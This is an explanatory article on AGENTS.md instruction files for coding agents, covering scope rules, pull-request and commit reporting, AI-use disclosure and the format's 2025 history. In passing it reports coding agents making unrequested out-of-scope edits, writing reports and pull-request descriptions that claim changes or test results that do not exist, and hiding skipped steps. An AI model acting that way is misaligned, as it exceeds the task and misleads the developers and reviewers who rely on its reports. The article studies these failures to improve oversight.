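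This is a good rule because the developer learns about the dead code without having to review an extra edit. But it covers only dead code. If the agent notices a bug that makes gift cards expire early, the closest instruction is not to refactor things that "aren't broken", which doesn't apply to a bug. A project that copies the text could replace "dead code" with "problem". The section also has no rule about reporting an out-of-scope change that the agent made anyway.

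Chang's file is very probably the "common set of behavioural guidelines for coding agents" that Zarzycki found in 32 instruction sets. Zarzycki doesn't name or reproduce the text, so the evidence for the match is indirect. Chang's file opens with "Behavioral guidelines to reduce common LLM coding mistakes" and was almost nine months old at the time of the census. The census counted text as shared if at least 80 characters appeared word for word in the files of at least three owners, and the opening paragraph of Chang's file is long enough to meet that minimum.

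The 32 instruction sets are only about 0.5% of those in the census, which is surprisingly few for such a popular text. However, exact matching misses edited copies, and developers can install the guidelines as a plugin without adding anything to the project's file. The stars also don't show that the rules work. Agentpedia found no test results in the repository, and Karpathy wrote that the problems persisted despite "a few simple attempts" to fix them through CLAUDE.md.

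### How an agent can tell what is in scope

An agent can start with the wording of the task to work out which changes it covers. "Fix the failing discount test" states an outcome but doesn't limit what the agent may change. A developer can set a limit by adding "change only the discount code". *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which removing an explicit statement of scope from the prompt raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%.

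The instruction file can also name paths that are off limits or need approval. A program can check such a rule, but the rule doesn't separate necessary edits from unnecessary ones. If the rule confined the agent to `discounts/`, the program would flag a necessary edit to `lib/dates.js` and allow a pointless rename in `discounts/expiry.js`.

Chang's guidelines have a finer test: "Every changed line should trace directly to the user's request." But an agent that reasons for long enough can trace a great deal to a request. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a task to add a `header_rows` option to the code that writes tables in a text format in Astropy, an astronomy library. A model working alone wrote a 24-line patch that passed the benchmark's hidden tests. In another set-up, a reviewer model generated a question during planning about what would happen if a user called `read()` separately.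 A critic model didn't reject this as out of scope, so the main agent removed an existing setting and added a `read()` method. The resulting 32-line patch failed the hidden tests.

*Adversarial Review* treats the additions as scope creep. It was reasonable to consider reading, since someone who writes a table with extra header rows may well want to read it back. But the request didn't mention reading, so the agent should have asked the user about it or mentioned it in the report.

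A stricter test is whether the requested code would work without the edit. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) labels an edit as extra if it has no counterpart in the human version of the change and the requested code doesn't mechanically require it. Imports, helper functions and type definitions that the requested code uses count as required. An agent has no human version to compare with, but it can check whether the requested code needs the edit. If it isn't sure, it can undo the edit and run the tests again. This doesn't settle every case, because removing a useful error message might not make any test fail.

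### An example with six edits

Suppose nobody was available to answer the question about gift cards. The agent left `isPast` alone and wrote a new function, `endOfDay`, for the discount check to call. Its diff contains six edits:

| File | Edit | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `discounts/expiry.js` | Codes last until the end of their expiry date | Implied by the task |
| `lib/dates.js` | New function `endOfDay`, which the check calls | Needed indirectly |
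| `CHANGELOG.md` | One line about the fix | Required by AGENTS.md |
| `discounts/expiry.js` | Variable renamed in a different function | Not needed |
| `discounts/banner.js` | Unused function deleted | Not needed |
| `shipping/dates.js` | Deadline for same-day delivery now uses `endOfDay` | Not needed |

The first file appears twice because it contains both the fix and an unnecessary rename. The shop's original reporting rule, "Name every file you changed outside the task", wouldn't cover the rename because the file is part of the task. The rule should refer to changes instead of files.

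The shipping edit is the most dangerous of the six. It looks like sensible reuse of a new function, but it could let customers order at 11 p.m. for delivery the same day. A disclosure should therefore put it first among the unneeded changes and explain the effect:

> I made three changes the task did not need. `shipping/dates.js` now uses `endOfDay`, which may move the deadline for same-day delivery to midnight. I also renamed a variable in `discounts/expiry.js` and deleted an unused function from `discounts/banner.js`. Two changes outside the discount code were needed. I added `endOfDay` to `lib/dates.js` because the fix calls it, and I added a changelog line because AGENTS.md requires one. I also noticed that gift cards stop working at the start of their expiry date, which may be the same bug, but I did not change that.

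Undoing the three unneeded edits and writing "none" in the first paragraph would be better still. Apache Airflow requires the agent to review the full diff before pushing and "remove any unrelated changes". The agent should undo only its own lines, because the developer may have unfinished work in the same files.

The shop could put all this into its AGENTS.md:

```md
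## Changes outside the task
- Do not rename, reformat or tidy code unless the task needs it.
- Ask before you change how shared code behaves. If nobody can answer,
  leave that behaviour alone and mention it in the report.
- Before you report, read the full diff. Undo any edit of yours that
  neither the task nor this file requires.
- Report any unneeded change that remains, and any needed change
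  outside the code the task is about.
- If you notice another problem, describe it but do not fix it.
```

### Generated files and formatters

Some tools change far more lines than the agent does, including programs that generate files from another source. A project may want agents to update these generated files without ever editing them by hand. In an example from *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026), the code in `packages/client/generated/` comes from `schemas/openapi.yaml`. The sample rule forbids direct edits to the generated folder and, when a change affects the public schema, requires the agent to edit the schema file, run `pnpm generate:client` and include the result. A rule that says only "Do not edit generated files" is weaker because the agent has to work out which files those are.

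A small schema edit could add hundreds of generated lines to the diff, all in scope under Kearns's rule. If the generator has changed since the last run, some of those lines may be unrelated to the task. The report should give the command that generated them, so that a reviewer can run it and compare the output instead of reading every line. Chromium's AI coding policy mentions a precedent for also separating automatic changes from manual ones, with the automatic changes and the steps to reproduce them in one patchset (an uploaded version of a proposed change) and manual edits in later ones.

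Projects disagree about formatters. Apache Airflow requires agents to run its formatter on every Python file they create or modify, while Apache Groovy forbids reformatting beyond the lines a change touches. Both rules can make sense, because running a formatter affects only the agent's new lines if the existing code already follows its style, but might rewrite the whole file if the code has an older style.

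Before its first edit, an agent can run the formatter in checking mode to see whether it would change the file. If it would, the agent should leave the old lines alone or put the formatting in a separate commit. Apache Groovy requires a bug fix, a refactor and a formatting pass to be three separate commits or pull requests. Formatting can also do harm that tests won't catch. The Apache Software Foundation's draft warns that reformatting a file can separate a licence notice from the code it covers.

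### When the instruction file requires more work

The changelog line in the example is in scope because a rule in the repository requires it, even though the developer never mentioned it. Apache Airflow similarly requires a short "newsfragment" for any change users will notice. Both would fail Chang's test if it were read literally, since neither traces directly to the user's request. A project that copies his guidelines should therefore reword the test to allow changes that trace to "the request or a rule in this file".

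That exception is safe for narrow rules. "Add one changelog line for each fix" has an obvious limit, but "keep the documentation up to date" could lead an agent that only needed to update the page on discount codes to rewrite the whole manual. The broader rule needs a limit, such as "update documentation that your change makes wrong". In either case, the agent's report should name the rule that required the extra work, as the sample disclosure does for the changelog, so that a developer who finds the work excessive knows which line of AGENTS.md to change.

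The request can also rule out changes to other files. If the developer types "change only `discounts/expiry.js`", that overrides the changelog rule. The agent should leave `CHANGELOG.md` unchanged and report that it did not add the required entry. It also can't add `endOfDay` to `lib/dates.js`, so it has to put the function in `discounts/expiry.js` or explain why the fix needs a second file.

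## Reports in pull requests and commit messages

An agent normally gives its final report in a chat that only one developer sees. If that developer then opens a pull request, the reviewers get the diff and the description but not the chat. If the agent reported that it never ran a new migration on real orders, the reviewers see that warning only if somebody copies it into the description. Some instruction files therefore have rules about what the agent writes in the description and the commit message. Reviewers read the description while they are deciding whether to accept the change. Git stores the commit message with the code's history, so a developer who wonders about a line two years later can look up the commit that introduced it and read the reason.

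Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code-review experience, and 77.8% reported that more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Respondents wanted a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later, but they did not generally reject AI-written code on principle. Most of what they wanted has to come from the pull request description, since a diff contains little of it.

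### What projects require in the description

Zarzycki found rules on pull request descriptions in 1,345 instruction files, about a fifth of those whose contents he analysed. These are the shares of the 1,345 that require or prohibit some of the main elements:

| Element of the description | Require | Prohibit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test plan or verification evidence | 27.2% | 4.4% |
| The project's template, filled in | 24.2% | 1.6% |
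| Links to issues and related pull requests | 23.3% | 1.3% |
| Summary of the change and its effect | 17.8% | 0.1% |
| Screenshots or recordings | 15.6% | 1.1% |
| Motivation, problem or root cause | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| Brevity | 9.3% | 4.8% |
| Disclosure of AI use | 5.7% | 1.9% |
| Risks, limitations and unverified items | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Accuracy, and agreement with the final diff | 4.7% | 1.0% |

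These labels are also uncorrected, and those in the last column need particular care because they can depend on how a rule is worded. The 1.0% labeled as prohibiting an accurate description probably have rules such as "do not describe changes you have since removed".

A test plan lists the checks that support the change. Because it is called a plan, an agent can comply by listing checks that nobody has run yet. A better rule requires the agent to separate the checks it ran, with their results, from those it asks the reviewer to run. Many projects run the test suite automatically on every pull request, so the most useful entries are often results the automatic run doesn't produce, such as "the new test fails on the old code."

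A template is a Markdown file with the headings and checkboxes that a project wants in every description. GitHub puts it into the web form automatically, but an agent that supplies its own text from the command line has to find the template and copy it, which is probably one reason to mention it in AGENTS.md. The template may contain a test plan, so the 27.2% probably understates how many of these projects want a test plan. Templates also have boxes such as "I have read and understood this change". An agent can tick these too, so the rule should reserve them for a person.

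Rules that require a pull request to state risks, limitations and unverified items are disclosure rules. Five times as many files require the agent to show evidence of what it checked as require it to say what it did not check. A reviewer who sees three passing checks in a test plan may well assume that an obvious but unlisted fourth check passed too, so it seems more files should require agents to report what they did not check.

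### A description for the discount fix

Suppose the shop's agent has undone its unneeded edits and is ready to open a pull request. Under rules like these, the description might read:

```md
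## Summary
Discount codes now work until the end of their expiry date, New York time.
They used to stop working at the start of that date.
```

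## Test plan
- [x] `npm test` at commit 4f2a91c: 215 passed, none failed or skipped
- [x] New test accepts a code at 11:30 p.m. on its expiry date
      (it fails on the old code)
- [ ] For the reviewer: try an expiring code on the test site,
      which I cannot reach

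## Risks and unverified items
- I did not test the days when the clocks change.
- Gift cards stop working at the start of their expiry date. This may be
  the same bug. I did not change it.

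## Changes outside the discount code
- `lib/dates.js`: new function `endOfDay`, which the fix calls
- `CHANGELOG.md`: one line, which AGENTS.md requires

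## AI use
Claude Code wrote the code and this description.
Person who has read both:
```

The agent leaves the last line blank because it can't verify whether anyone has read the code. The developer should fill it in before asking for a review. If it is still blank, the reviewer can see that nobody has confirmed reading the code.

A description of a small fix shouldn't be much longer than this. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) reports that the Apache Flink project closes pull requests that look like unedited AI output, and that its policy lists "walls of unreviewed prose" as one sign.

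Some projects don't allow the agent to write to reviewers. Of the 281 AI policies that Hora and colleagues examined, 27.8% forbid AI in communication such as comments, discussions and review feedback, often while allowing it in code. It may be unclear whether such a ban covers the pull request description. If it does, the agent can still report to the developer, who then writes the description.

### Keeping the description in line with the diff

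A description can become wrong within a day if the code changes after the agent writes it. Suppose the reviewer replies that gift cards should also last until the end of the day. The agent corrects the shared function `isPast`, has the discount check call it again and deletes `endOfDay`. The description still lists gift cards as unchanged and `endOfDay` as a new function in `lib/dates.js`. Its test results are also from the older commit, though a careful reader can notice that from the commit number.

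The conversation below a pull request's description explains later changes, but someone who arrives afterwards will probably read the description first. A rule could require the agent to compare the description with the full diff after every push and correct anything that is no longer true. "Update the description if needed" is weaker, because the agent may judge from memory that nothing needs updating.

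In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), Gong, Pinna and colleagues scored 23,247 pull requests by five agents from 0 to 1 on how well the description matched the code changes. They based 40% of the score on whether the kinds of file mentioned in the description appeared in the diff, 30% on whether the description's length suited the amount of changed code, and 30% on whether its wording suited the type of task. They counted the 406 pull requests (1.7%) that scored below 0.61 as clear mismatches.

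The 1.7% is far below the 37% of reports with an unfaithful claim in Yang and colleagues' sample, but the two studies measure different things. The score can detect a description that mentions new tests when the diff contains no test files, but it can't be used to check whether "all tests pass" is true. It also missed 45% of the clear mismatches in the 600 hand-labelled pull requests, so 1.7% shouldn't be read as the share of descriptions with errors.

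The researchers also read 432 descriptions with partial or clear mismatches. In 45.4%, the main problem was that the description claimed changes the code didn't contain. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% had placeholder or boilerplate text.

Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with clear mismatches and 80.0% of the others. Much of this gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests. Projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some agents announced a change and never finished it, a problem that a better description wouldn't have fixed. Without Copilot, the published figures give acceptance rates of roughly 62% for mismatched pull requests and 82% for the others. A gap also remained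 when the researchers controlled for agent, task type and change size, so an accurate description may well help, but probably by much less than the difference between 28.3% and 80.0%.

### What to put in the commit message

Rules on commit messages are mostly about format. Zarzycki found them in 1,739 files:

| Element of the commit message | Require | Prohibit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional Commits or a similar structured first line | 36.7% | 1.8% |
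| Particular commit types | 23.5% | 0.6% |
| Rationale and description of the change | 12.6% | 2.0% |
| Reference to an issue or pull request | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| One logical change per commit | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Sign-off, signing or human authorship | 5.9% | 1.9% |
| AI attribution | 3.5% | 7.4% |

In the Conventional Commits format, the first line begins with a label such as `fix:` or `docs:`. None of the census's categories for commit messages covers test results or unverified work, so projects that want this information usually ask for it in the pull request.

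That division makes sense for test results, since "215 passed" is of little use to anyone two years later. It makes less sense for a limitation that stays in the code. If the developers merge the discount fix without correcting gift cards, the person who eventually investigates the gift cards may find the commit long before they find the pull request. The message could be:

```text
fix: accept discount codes until the end of their expiry date

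Codes stopped working at the start of the date. The check now uses
endOfDay, in New York time. Gift cards still use isPast.

Assisted-by: Claude Code
```

The last line is a trailer, a labelled, machine-readable line at the end of a commit message. Some agents add one by default, commonly `Co-authored-by`, which lists the agent as an additional author of the commit.

### Whether to disclose the use of AI

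Disclosing that an agent helped write the code is separate from disclosing what the agent skipped or changed beyond the task. A reviewer can't learn from the trailer "Assisted-by: Claude Code" that nobody ran the migration on real orders, and a developer writing by hand could have skipped the same test. A project may want either disclosure or both, but its AGENTS.md should not allow a trailer as a substitute for a list of gaps.

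Projects disagree about AI disclosure more openly than about any other reporting rule. In the census, more files require disclosure in pull requests than prohibit it (5.7% against 1.9%), but more prohibit attribution in commit messages than require it (7.4% against 3.5%). Zarzycki found that the projects requiring disclosure in pull requests are mostly not the ones banning it from commits, so the difference mostly doesn't come from projects that want the information in the pull request but not in the permanent history.

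The usual argument for disclosing AI use is that it helps reviewers. ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, requires disclosure so that maintainers can "understand the context of the contribution and perform appropriate reviews" (quoted in Hora and Robbes, 2026, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*). Electron, a toolkit for desktop applications, encourages an `Assisted-By` trailer for the same reason and adds that it does not use disclosure to police tools. Contributors need that assurance because they have little reason to disclose AI use if reviewers will hold it against them.

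Some projects ask for less disclosure of AI use. ClickHouse, a database project, doesn't require any because it regards AI as a normal tool, comparable to a code editor or a keyboard. According to Hora and colleagues, the Python library `requests` lets contributors use a language model but requires them to remove its co-author tags and "take full ownership of every line". The Linux kernel's developers recently dropped their requirement to name the model in commit messages, to "avoid free advertising to proprietary software companies".

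The argument about ownership is a good reason not to list an agent as an author, since an agent can't answer for the code next year. It is a weaker reason to hide that an agent took part, because removing the tag doesn't make anyone read the code more carefully. RustPython, a Python interpreter written in Rust, has a better rule, which requires an `Assisted-by` trailer with the agent and model and forbids `Co-authored-by`. A project that objects to advertising could use the same trailer without a product name.

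Many projects ask contributors to sign off each commit under the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code. The analyst firm RedMonk describes this certificate as the emerging legal basis for AI policies, because the question becomes whether the contributor can truthfully sign. An agent that adds the developer's sign-off by itself defeats the purpose of the sign-off, so a project that uses the certificate should forbid this in AGENTS.md.

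### What studies of AI policies found

AI policies are much more likely to require disclosure than instruction files are. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub repositories. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required disclosure and 74% required a human to take part, usually by reviewing and understanding the code. Their later study with Zacchiroli covered 2,000 repositories and 36 well-known projects and organisations, and found 281 policies. Of those, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code, 48.8% required disclosure and 4.6% explicitly did not require it.

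Hora and colleagues take the rise from 78% to 83.3% as a sign that projects are not becoming more restrictive. They may be right, but the comparison is weak because the samples differ and the earlier study counted policies that "discourage" AI as negative, while the later one counted only those that forbid it.

The 48.8% and the census's 5.7% are compatible, because the first is a share of AI policies and the second a share of instruction files with pull request rules. Most of the policies are also outside agent files. Of the 245 popular repositories with a policy in the later study, 228 had one in their contribution guidelines, such as CONTRIBUTING.md, and 34 had one in an agent file such as AGENTS.md. The 34 is probably too low, because the search considered only agent files that contained the word "policy". Codex and Claude Code don't load CONTRIBUTING.md at the start of a session, so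 an agent could break a disclosure rule it never received. Adding one line to AGENTS.md with the required wording and location would fix that.

The wording matters because the projects have no standard one. The policies in the later study named a location for disclosure 105 times, of which 68 were the pull request description and 28 the commit message. The required content varies more. A description of how contributors used AI was the most common requirement, followed by the name of the agent, and only nine policies required the model version. Some policies apply only to "significant" or "substantial" use, so an agent has to guess what counts. The policy of the game engine Godot is more specific, presuming that changes under 15 lines are trivial. PicoClaw, an AI assistant project, has contributors choose between fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated and mostly human-written. An agent can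 follow that more easily, though it may not know how much the developer rewrote afterwards.

Policies may also change what people disclose. Rahman and colleagues report that Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich (2026) found more disclosure of AI use and richer discussion during review in repositories with explicit AI policies. The policies may not have caused the difference, because maintainers who write them may already have been more attentive reviewers.

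### How attribution bans distort counts

Researchers often count AI-written commits by searching for the traces that agents leave, and a ban on attribution removes some of the most useful ones. Suppose two projects each have 1,000 commits, 400 of them written with Claude Code. If the first project keeps the attribution trailers and the second prohibits them, a count based on trailers would give 40% for the first and 0% for the second.

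Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found 850,157 Claude Code commits in a collection of public repositories from October 2025. Only 28,154 of them (3.3%) had Anthropic's address as the author. The researchers found the rest through co-author trailers and "Generated with Claude Code" lines in the commit messages. If every project had removed those trailers and lines, the same search would have found about 97% fewer commits, even though people used the agent just as much.

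Actual bans are much rarer than that. Among about 6,000 repositories with instruction files, Zarzycki identified 141 whose files prohibit AI attribution, so bans probably have little effect on totals. Contribution guidelines may contain more bans, and developers can also turn attribution off without any rule. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, note that some agents have settings for how they identify themselves in commits.

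Differences between agents distort the totals more. In October 2025, Robbes and colleagues found about 2.7 million matches on GitHub for Claude Code's usual address in commits and only 305 for Codex's, but about 2.1 million for branch names beginning with `codex/`. Counting only commit trailers would therefore make Codex seem almost unused.

Bans matter most when researchers compare projects, because a project with a ban can appear to have no AI-written code. It is safer to treat its figure as missing than as zero. When Zarzycki tested whether projects with more AI-marked commits have more rules for agents, he did something similar by repeating the analysis without the 141 repositories.

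## Which conventions formed in 2025

In 2025, the makers of most major coding agents agreed on the name of a common instruction file and where agents should look for it. They left its contents, including any reporting rules, to each project.

### From one file per tool to AGENTS.md

In the first half of 2025, nearly every coding agent read a different file. Claude Code, which Anthropic released in February, read CLAUDE.md. The code editor Cursor used `.cursorrules` or a folder called `.cursor/rules`, and GitHub Copilot used `.github/copilot-instructions.md`. A website that campaigned for a single file, AGENT.md, listed ten tools that looked for nine different file names. A team that used three of these tools had to keep three copies of a rule such as "Run `npm test` before you say the task is done", and update all three when the rule changed.

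On 7 May, the coding agent Amp began to read AGENT.md, a file not named after any product. According to the announcement, also titled *AGENT.md*, the aim was to avoid having a separate file for every agent in a repository. Amp also offered to write the file from the instructions developers already had for other tools.

Nine days later, OpenAI introduced its cloud agent Codex, which read AGENTS.md. (Codex CLI, released a month before, had originally looked for `codex.md`.) Amp's developers cared more about having one standard than about keeping the name AGENT.md, and agreed to switch if OpenAI could get the domain agents.md. OpenAI got it, according to Amp's *From AGENT.md to AGENTS.md*. Amp made the change on 20 August and continued to read existing AGENT.md files. The first commit in the format's public repository is from 19 August, according to the AGENTS.md project page.

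Accounts of the format's origin differ. OpenAI (2025) says it created AGENTS.md internally to give Codex a predictable place to find a project's instructions, and released it in August. The AGENTS.md website credits a collaboration between Codex, Amp, Google's Jules, Cursor and Factory. Both accounts are partly right. The name came from OpenAI, and Codex was using it by May, but Amp had publicly proposed a shared file before Codex launched.

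### The move to a foundation

On 9 December 2025, OpenAI donated AGENTS.md to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the nonprofit Linux Foundation. OpenAI wrote that the donation would keep any single company from controlling the format's direction. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and the payments company Block contributed its agent, goose. The top tier of members also included Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025), and the foundation announced 97 more members in 2026.

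The foundation looks after the format, but each company decides what its own agent reads. Anthropic co-founded the foundation, yet Claude Code didn't read AGENTS.md directly until September 2026. In October 2025, Anthropic's documentation advised users to import AGENTS.md into CLAUDE.md (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026), published on the foundation's site in July 2026, lists Claude Code among the tools that had adopted the format. This overstated Claude Code's support, since it would still have loaded no project instructions at launch in a repository with only an AGENTS.md.

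According to OpenAI, more than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted AGENTS.md by the time of the donation. That is a small share of GitHub. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2026) looked for AGENTS.md and three similar files in 10,000 popular, mature repositories and found at least one in only 466 (5%).

Zarzycki's census shows how quickly the preferred name changed. For each repository that has an instruction file today, he looked up which of the two names appeared there first:

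| First file added | New adopters | AGENTS.md first | CLAUDE.md first | Both at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January–August 2025 | 536 | 23.9% | 73.7% | 2.4% |
| September–December 2025 | 759 | 54.2% | 36.8% | 9.1% |
| January–April 2026 | 2,178 | 48.3% | 35.9% | 15.8% |
| May–16 October 2026 | 2,532 | 60.0% | 17.1% | 22.9% |

The share of projects that began with CLAUDE.md halved right after the August launch, then barely changed until May 2026. Some projects that seem to have started with AGENTS.md had renamed an older CLAUDE.md, but Zarzycki estimates that correcting for this would raise the latest share from 17.1% to at most 21%. He could date only files that still exist, so a project that deleted its CLAUDE.md could be counted under the wrong file name or missed.

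In 396 repositories that began with CLAUDE.md, the maintainers later turned that file into a pointer to AGENTS.md. About two-thirds of them did so in the same commit that created AGENTS.md, which suggests that they moved their existing instructions there instead of writing new ones.

The table also shows that 78% of these projects added their first file in 2026. The 2025 conventions therefore came from a fairly small group of early adopters, and most projects started after the file name and basic format were in place.

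### What the format fixes

The AGENTS.md website sets out only a few conventions. The file is ordinary Markdown, is named AGENTS.md and sits in the repository's top folder. Large projects can put more AGENTS.md files in subfolders, and the one nearest the edited code takes precedence.

The format has no required fields, so it doesn't require a reporting section. The site suggests a project overview, build and test commands, code style, testing instructions and security considerations, and it also mentions commit messages and pull requests. It doesn't mention what an agent should write to the user at the end of a task. The starting template in Kearns's August 2026 guidance for the foundation has a "Validation" heading for what an agent should check before a change is complete, but no heading for what it should report.

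Plain Markdown makes instruction files easy to write, but a harness can't reliably pick out one rule and act on it, so the model has to find the rule, interpret it and decide when it applies. If the format had a field for the command that must pass before a task is done, any harness could run that command and show the result beside the agent's report.

The rules in Codex's system message from May 2025 were more detailed than the website's. In the version OpenAI published, they said that an AGENTS.md might contain instructions about pull request messages and that these "should be respected". This was the closest the early rules came to covering reporting, and it applied to the message to reviewers but did not mention the final report. Codex's rule about citing test output in its final response came from the harness, so it applied whether or not the repository had an AGENTS.md. That rule explicitly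 excluded the text of the pull request, so maintainers who wanted the same evidence there had to ask for it.

The two texts also differ on nested files. Codex had to obey every AGENTS.md that covered a changed file, while the website says agents "read the nearest file in the directory tree". If an agent followed that wording literally while editing `shipping/dates.js` in the online shop, it would read only `shipping/AGENTS.md` and miss the reporting rules in the top folder, even though the shipping file doesn't contradict them. Codex and Claude Code avoid this problem because they combine the files they load. Kearns warns that agents can differ in how they find and combine the files, and advises projects with nested files to test the agents they rely on.

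### What researchers found in the files

Three studies from 2025 sorted the contents of instruction files by subject. *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (Chatlatanagulchai, Thonglek and colleagues) examined 253 CLAUDE.md files created between February and June. *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (Santos, Costa and colleagues) examined 328 CLAUDE.md files from 100 popular projects at the end of August. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues) collected 2,303 files written for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, and classified the contents of 332 by hand.

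These are the shares of files that covered each subject. A dash means that the subject isn't among the study's main categories:

| Subject | 253 CLAUDE.md files | 328 CLAUDE.md files | 332 of the 2,303 files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | 60.5% | 35.4% | 75.0% |
| Code style and implementation | 71.9% | 44.8% | 69.9% |
| Architecture | 64.8% | 72.6% | 67.7% |
| Development process | 37.2% | – | 63.3% |
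| Building, running and other commands | 77.1% | 33.2% | 62.3% |
| Project overview | 48.2% | 39.0% | 59.0% |
| The agent's role and behaviour | 15.4% | – | 24.4% |
| Security | 8.7% | – | 14.5% |

The columns are only roughly comparable. Santos and colleagues classified section titles without analysing each line below them, so a test command in a section called "Commands" did not count as testing. This probably explains much of the gap between their 35.4% and the other two figures. The studies also sampled different projects, and the largest used repositories where coding agents were already contributing.

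None of the studies has a category for reporting to the user. The closest in name covers the agent's role and behaviour, but the example in *Agent READMEs* describes the agent as an expert in two web development tools and is unrelated to reporting.

In the published examples, such rules appear under other categories. The AGENTS.md of Compass, an open-source web application, requires agents to run the core, web and backend tests whenever they change something. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues give this rule, which is close to a verification rule, as an example of testing. As an example of development process, they give another project's list of what a pull request must include, such as a summary, screenshots and migration notes. Santos and colleagues show a sample CLAUDE.md, adapted from Anthropic's documentation, whose "Workflow" section requires the agent to check the code's types when it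 finishes a series of changes. None of the three examples requires the agent to tell the user if a check failed or didn't run.

Compass's file also warns that the full test suite fails in restricted environments because it has to download a database program, so an agent that sees this failure can explain it in its report. But the file also says "All tests pass" beside the command for the web tests, and an agent could repeat that without running anything. It would be safer to give only the command and let the agent report the result.

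The files may have had disclosure rules even though the studies have no category for them. In both of their studies, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues started with the files' main headings, had language models suggest labels, and merged these into about 15 categories. A line such as "Tell me if you skipped a test" in a testing section would count as testing. Even Zarzycki's census, which classified individual statements, has no category for the final report. These studies therefore don't show how many files had disclosure rules in 2025.

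Mohsenimofidi and colleagues classified the headings in AGENTS.md files that occurred in at least two repositories. The most common of their 14 categories were conventions (50 headings), contribution guidelines (48) and architecture or structure (47). None of the categories is about reports, so a separate reporting section must have been rare, though they may have placed a few such sections under contribution guidelines. They concluded that AGENTS.md had no established content structure yet.

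Instructions about the agent itself may have become more common since. Zarzycki had a language model apply the 16 categories from *Agent READMEs* to his October 2026 files. After correcting for the model's tendency to assign too many labels, he estimated that 71% (95% interval 59% to 92%) had instructions in the category for the agent's role and behaviour, compared with 22% of the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files in the earlier study. The estimate is imprecise and the two sets of projects were chosen differently, so the increase over time could be much smaller than these figures suggest.

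### How the files grow

Many developers start from a generated draft. Claude Code and Codex have an `/init` command that writes one, and 15.8% of the instruction sets in Zarzycki's census have an opening line or set of headings associated with these commands. The true share of generated drafts could be higher, since other tools leave no recognisable trace.

A generated draft of an instruction file is a poor source of reporting rules. An agent can find the test command in the repository, but it can't learn from the code that the team wants every skipped migration step reported. Someone has to add that rule, often after a report has left out a skipped step.

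Developers keep adding to the files. In *Agent READMEs*, the typical change to a CLAUDE.md added 57 words, while typical deletions were below 15 words for all three kinds of file. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues read 169 commits to the ten AGENTS.md files with the longest histories; 78 added instructions to existing sections and 23 removed instructions. One removal was in rsyslog, a logging program, whose maintainers decided that agents should no longer run a particular style check.

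Adding rules gradually works well when they respond to real mistakes, but it can leave a file with several reporting rules that nobody has read together. Suppose the shop's developers wrote "End with a one-sentence summary" because reports were too long. Six months later, after an agent hid a skipped step, they added "List everything you skipped" at the bottom of the file. An agent can't always follow both rules. Before adding a reporting rule, developers can search the file for "report", "summary" and "done", and change the old line if there is one.

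### Always, ask first, never

The best-known advice on layout from this period is probably GitHub's *How to write a great agents.md*, from late 2025. It draws on an analysis of more than 2,500 files in public repositories and recommends covering six areas: commands, testing, project structure, code style, git workflow and boundaries. It divides boundaries into three groups, based on what the agent should always do, ask about first, or never do. In the starter template, the agent should always run the tests before a commit, ask before adding a dependency or changing the database structure, and never commit secrets such as passwords.

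Despite its title, the article is mainly about files in `.github/agents/`, where developers define specialist GitHub Copilot agents, such as one that only writes tests. Its examples are of this kind, whereas an AGENTS.md in the top folder guides any agent that works on the project. The article says that some files work and others fail, but doesn't explain how the author measured this. The layout is sensible advice, but the 2,500 files don't show that it makes agents behave better.

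Reporting isn't one of the six areas. The layout sorts actions by how much permission they need, and an agent doesn't need permission to report that a test failed. A project can still fit reporting rules into it:

```md
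## Boundaries
- Always: run `npm test` after your last edit and report the result.
- Ask first: new dependencies, database changes, changes to shared code.
- Never: commit passwords, delete a failing test, or write "done"
  if the tests did not run.
```

This is short and may be enough for a small project, but the middle line is incomplete. If the developer approves a new dependency halfway through a long task, the final report should list it, because a colleague who reads only the report won't know about the conversation. "Ask first, and list in the report what I approved" would cover this.

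The layout also mixes rules for the whole task with rules for the final report. Once a project has more than two or three reporting rules, a separate section called "Before you report a task as done" is easier to maintain.

No study has counted how many projects use the three groups, but 77.8% of the instruction sets in Zarzycki's census prohibit something. Prohibitions make up only 15.8% of the average project's directives, which are statements that require, forbid, recommend or permit something.

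### How projects phrase their rules

Mohsenimofidi and colleagues identified five ways of writing in the convention sections of AGENTS.md files. A section could describe what the project does, tell the agent what to do, forbid something, explain a rule or make it depend on a condition. The same reporting rule can take several of these forms:

| Style | A version for the shop |
| --- | --- |
| Descriptive | Reports in this project include test results. |
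| Prescriptive | Include the test results in your report. |
| Prohibitive | Do not report a task as done without test results. |
| Explanatory | Include the test results, because the reviewer does not rerun the tests. |
| Conditional | If you could not run the tests, give the reason in your report. |

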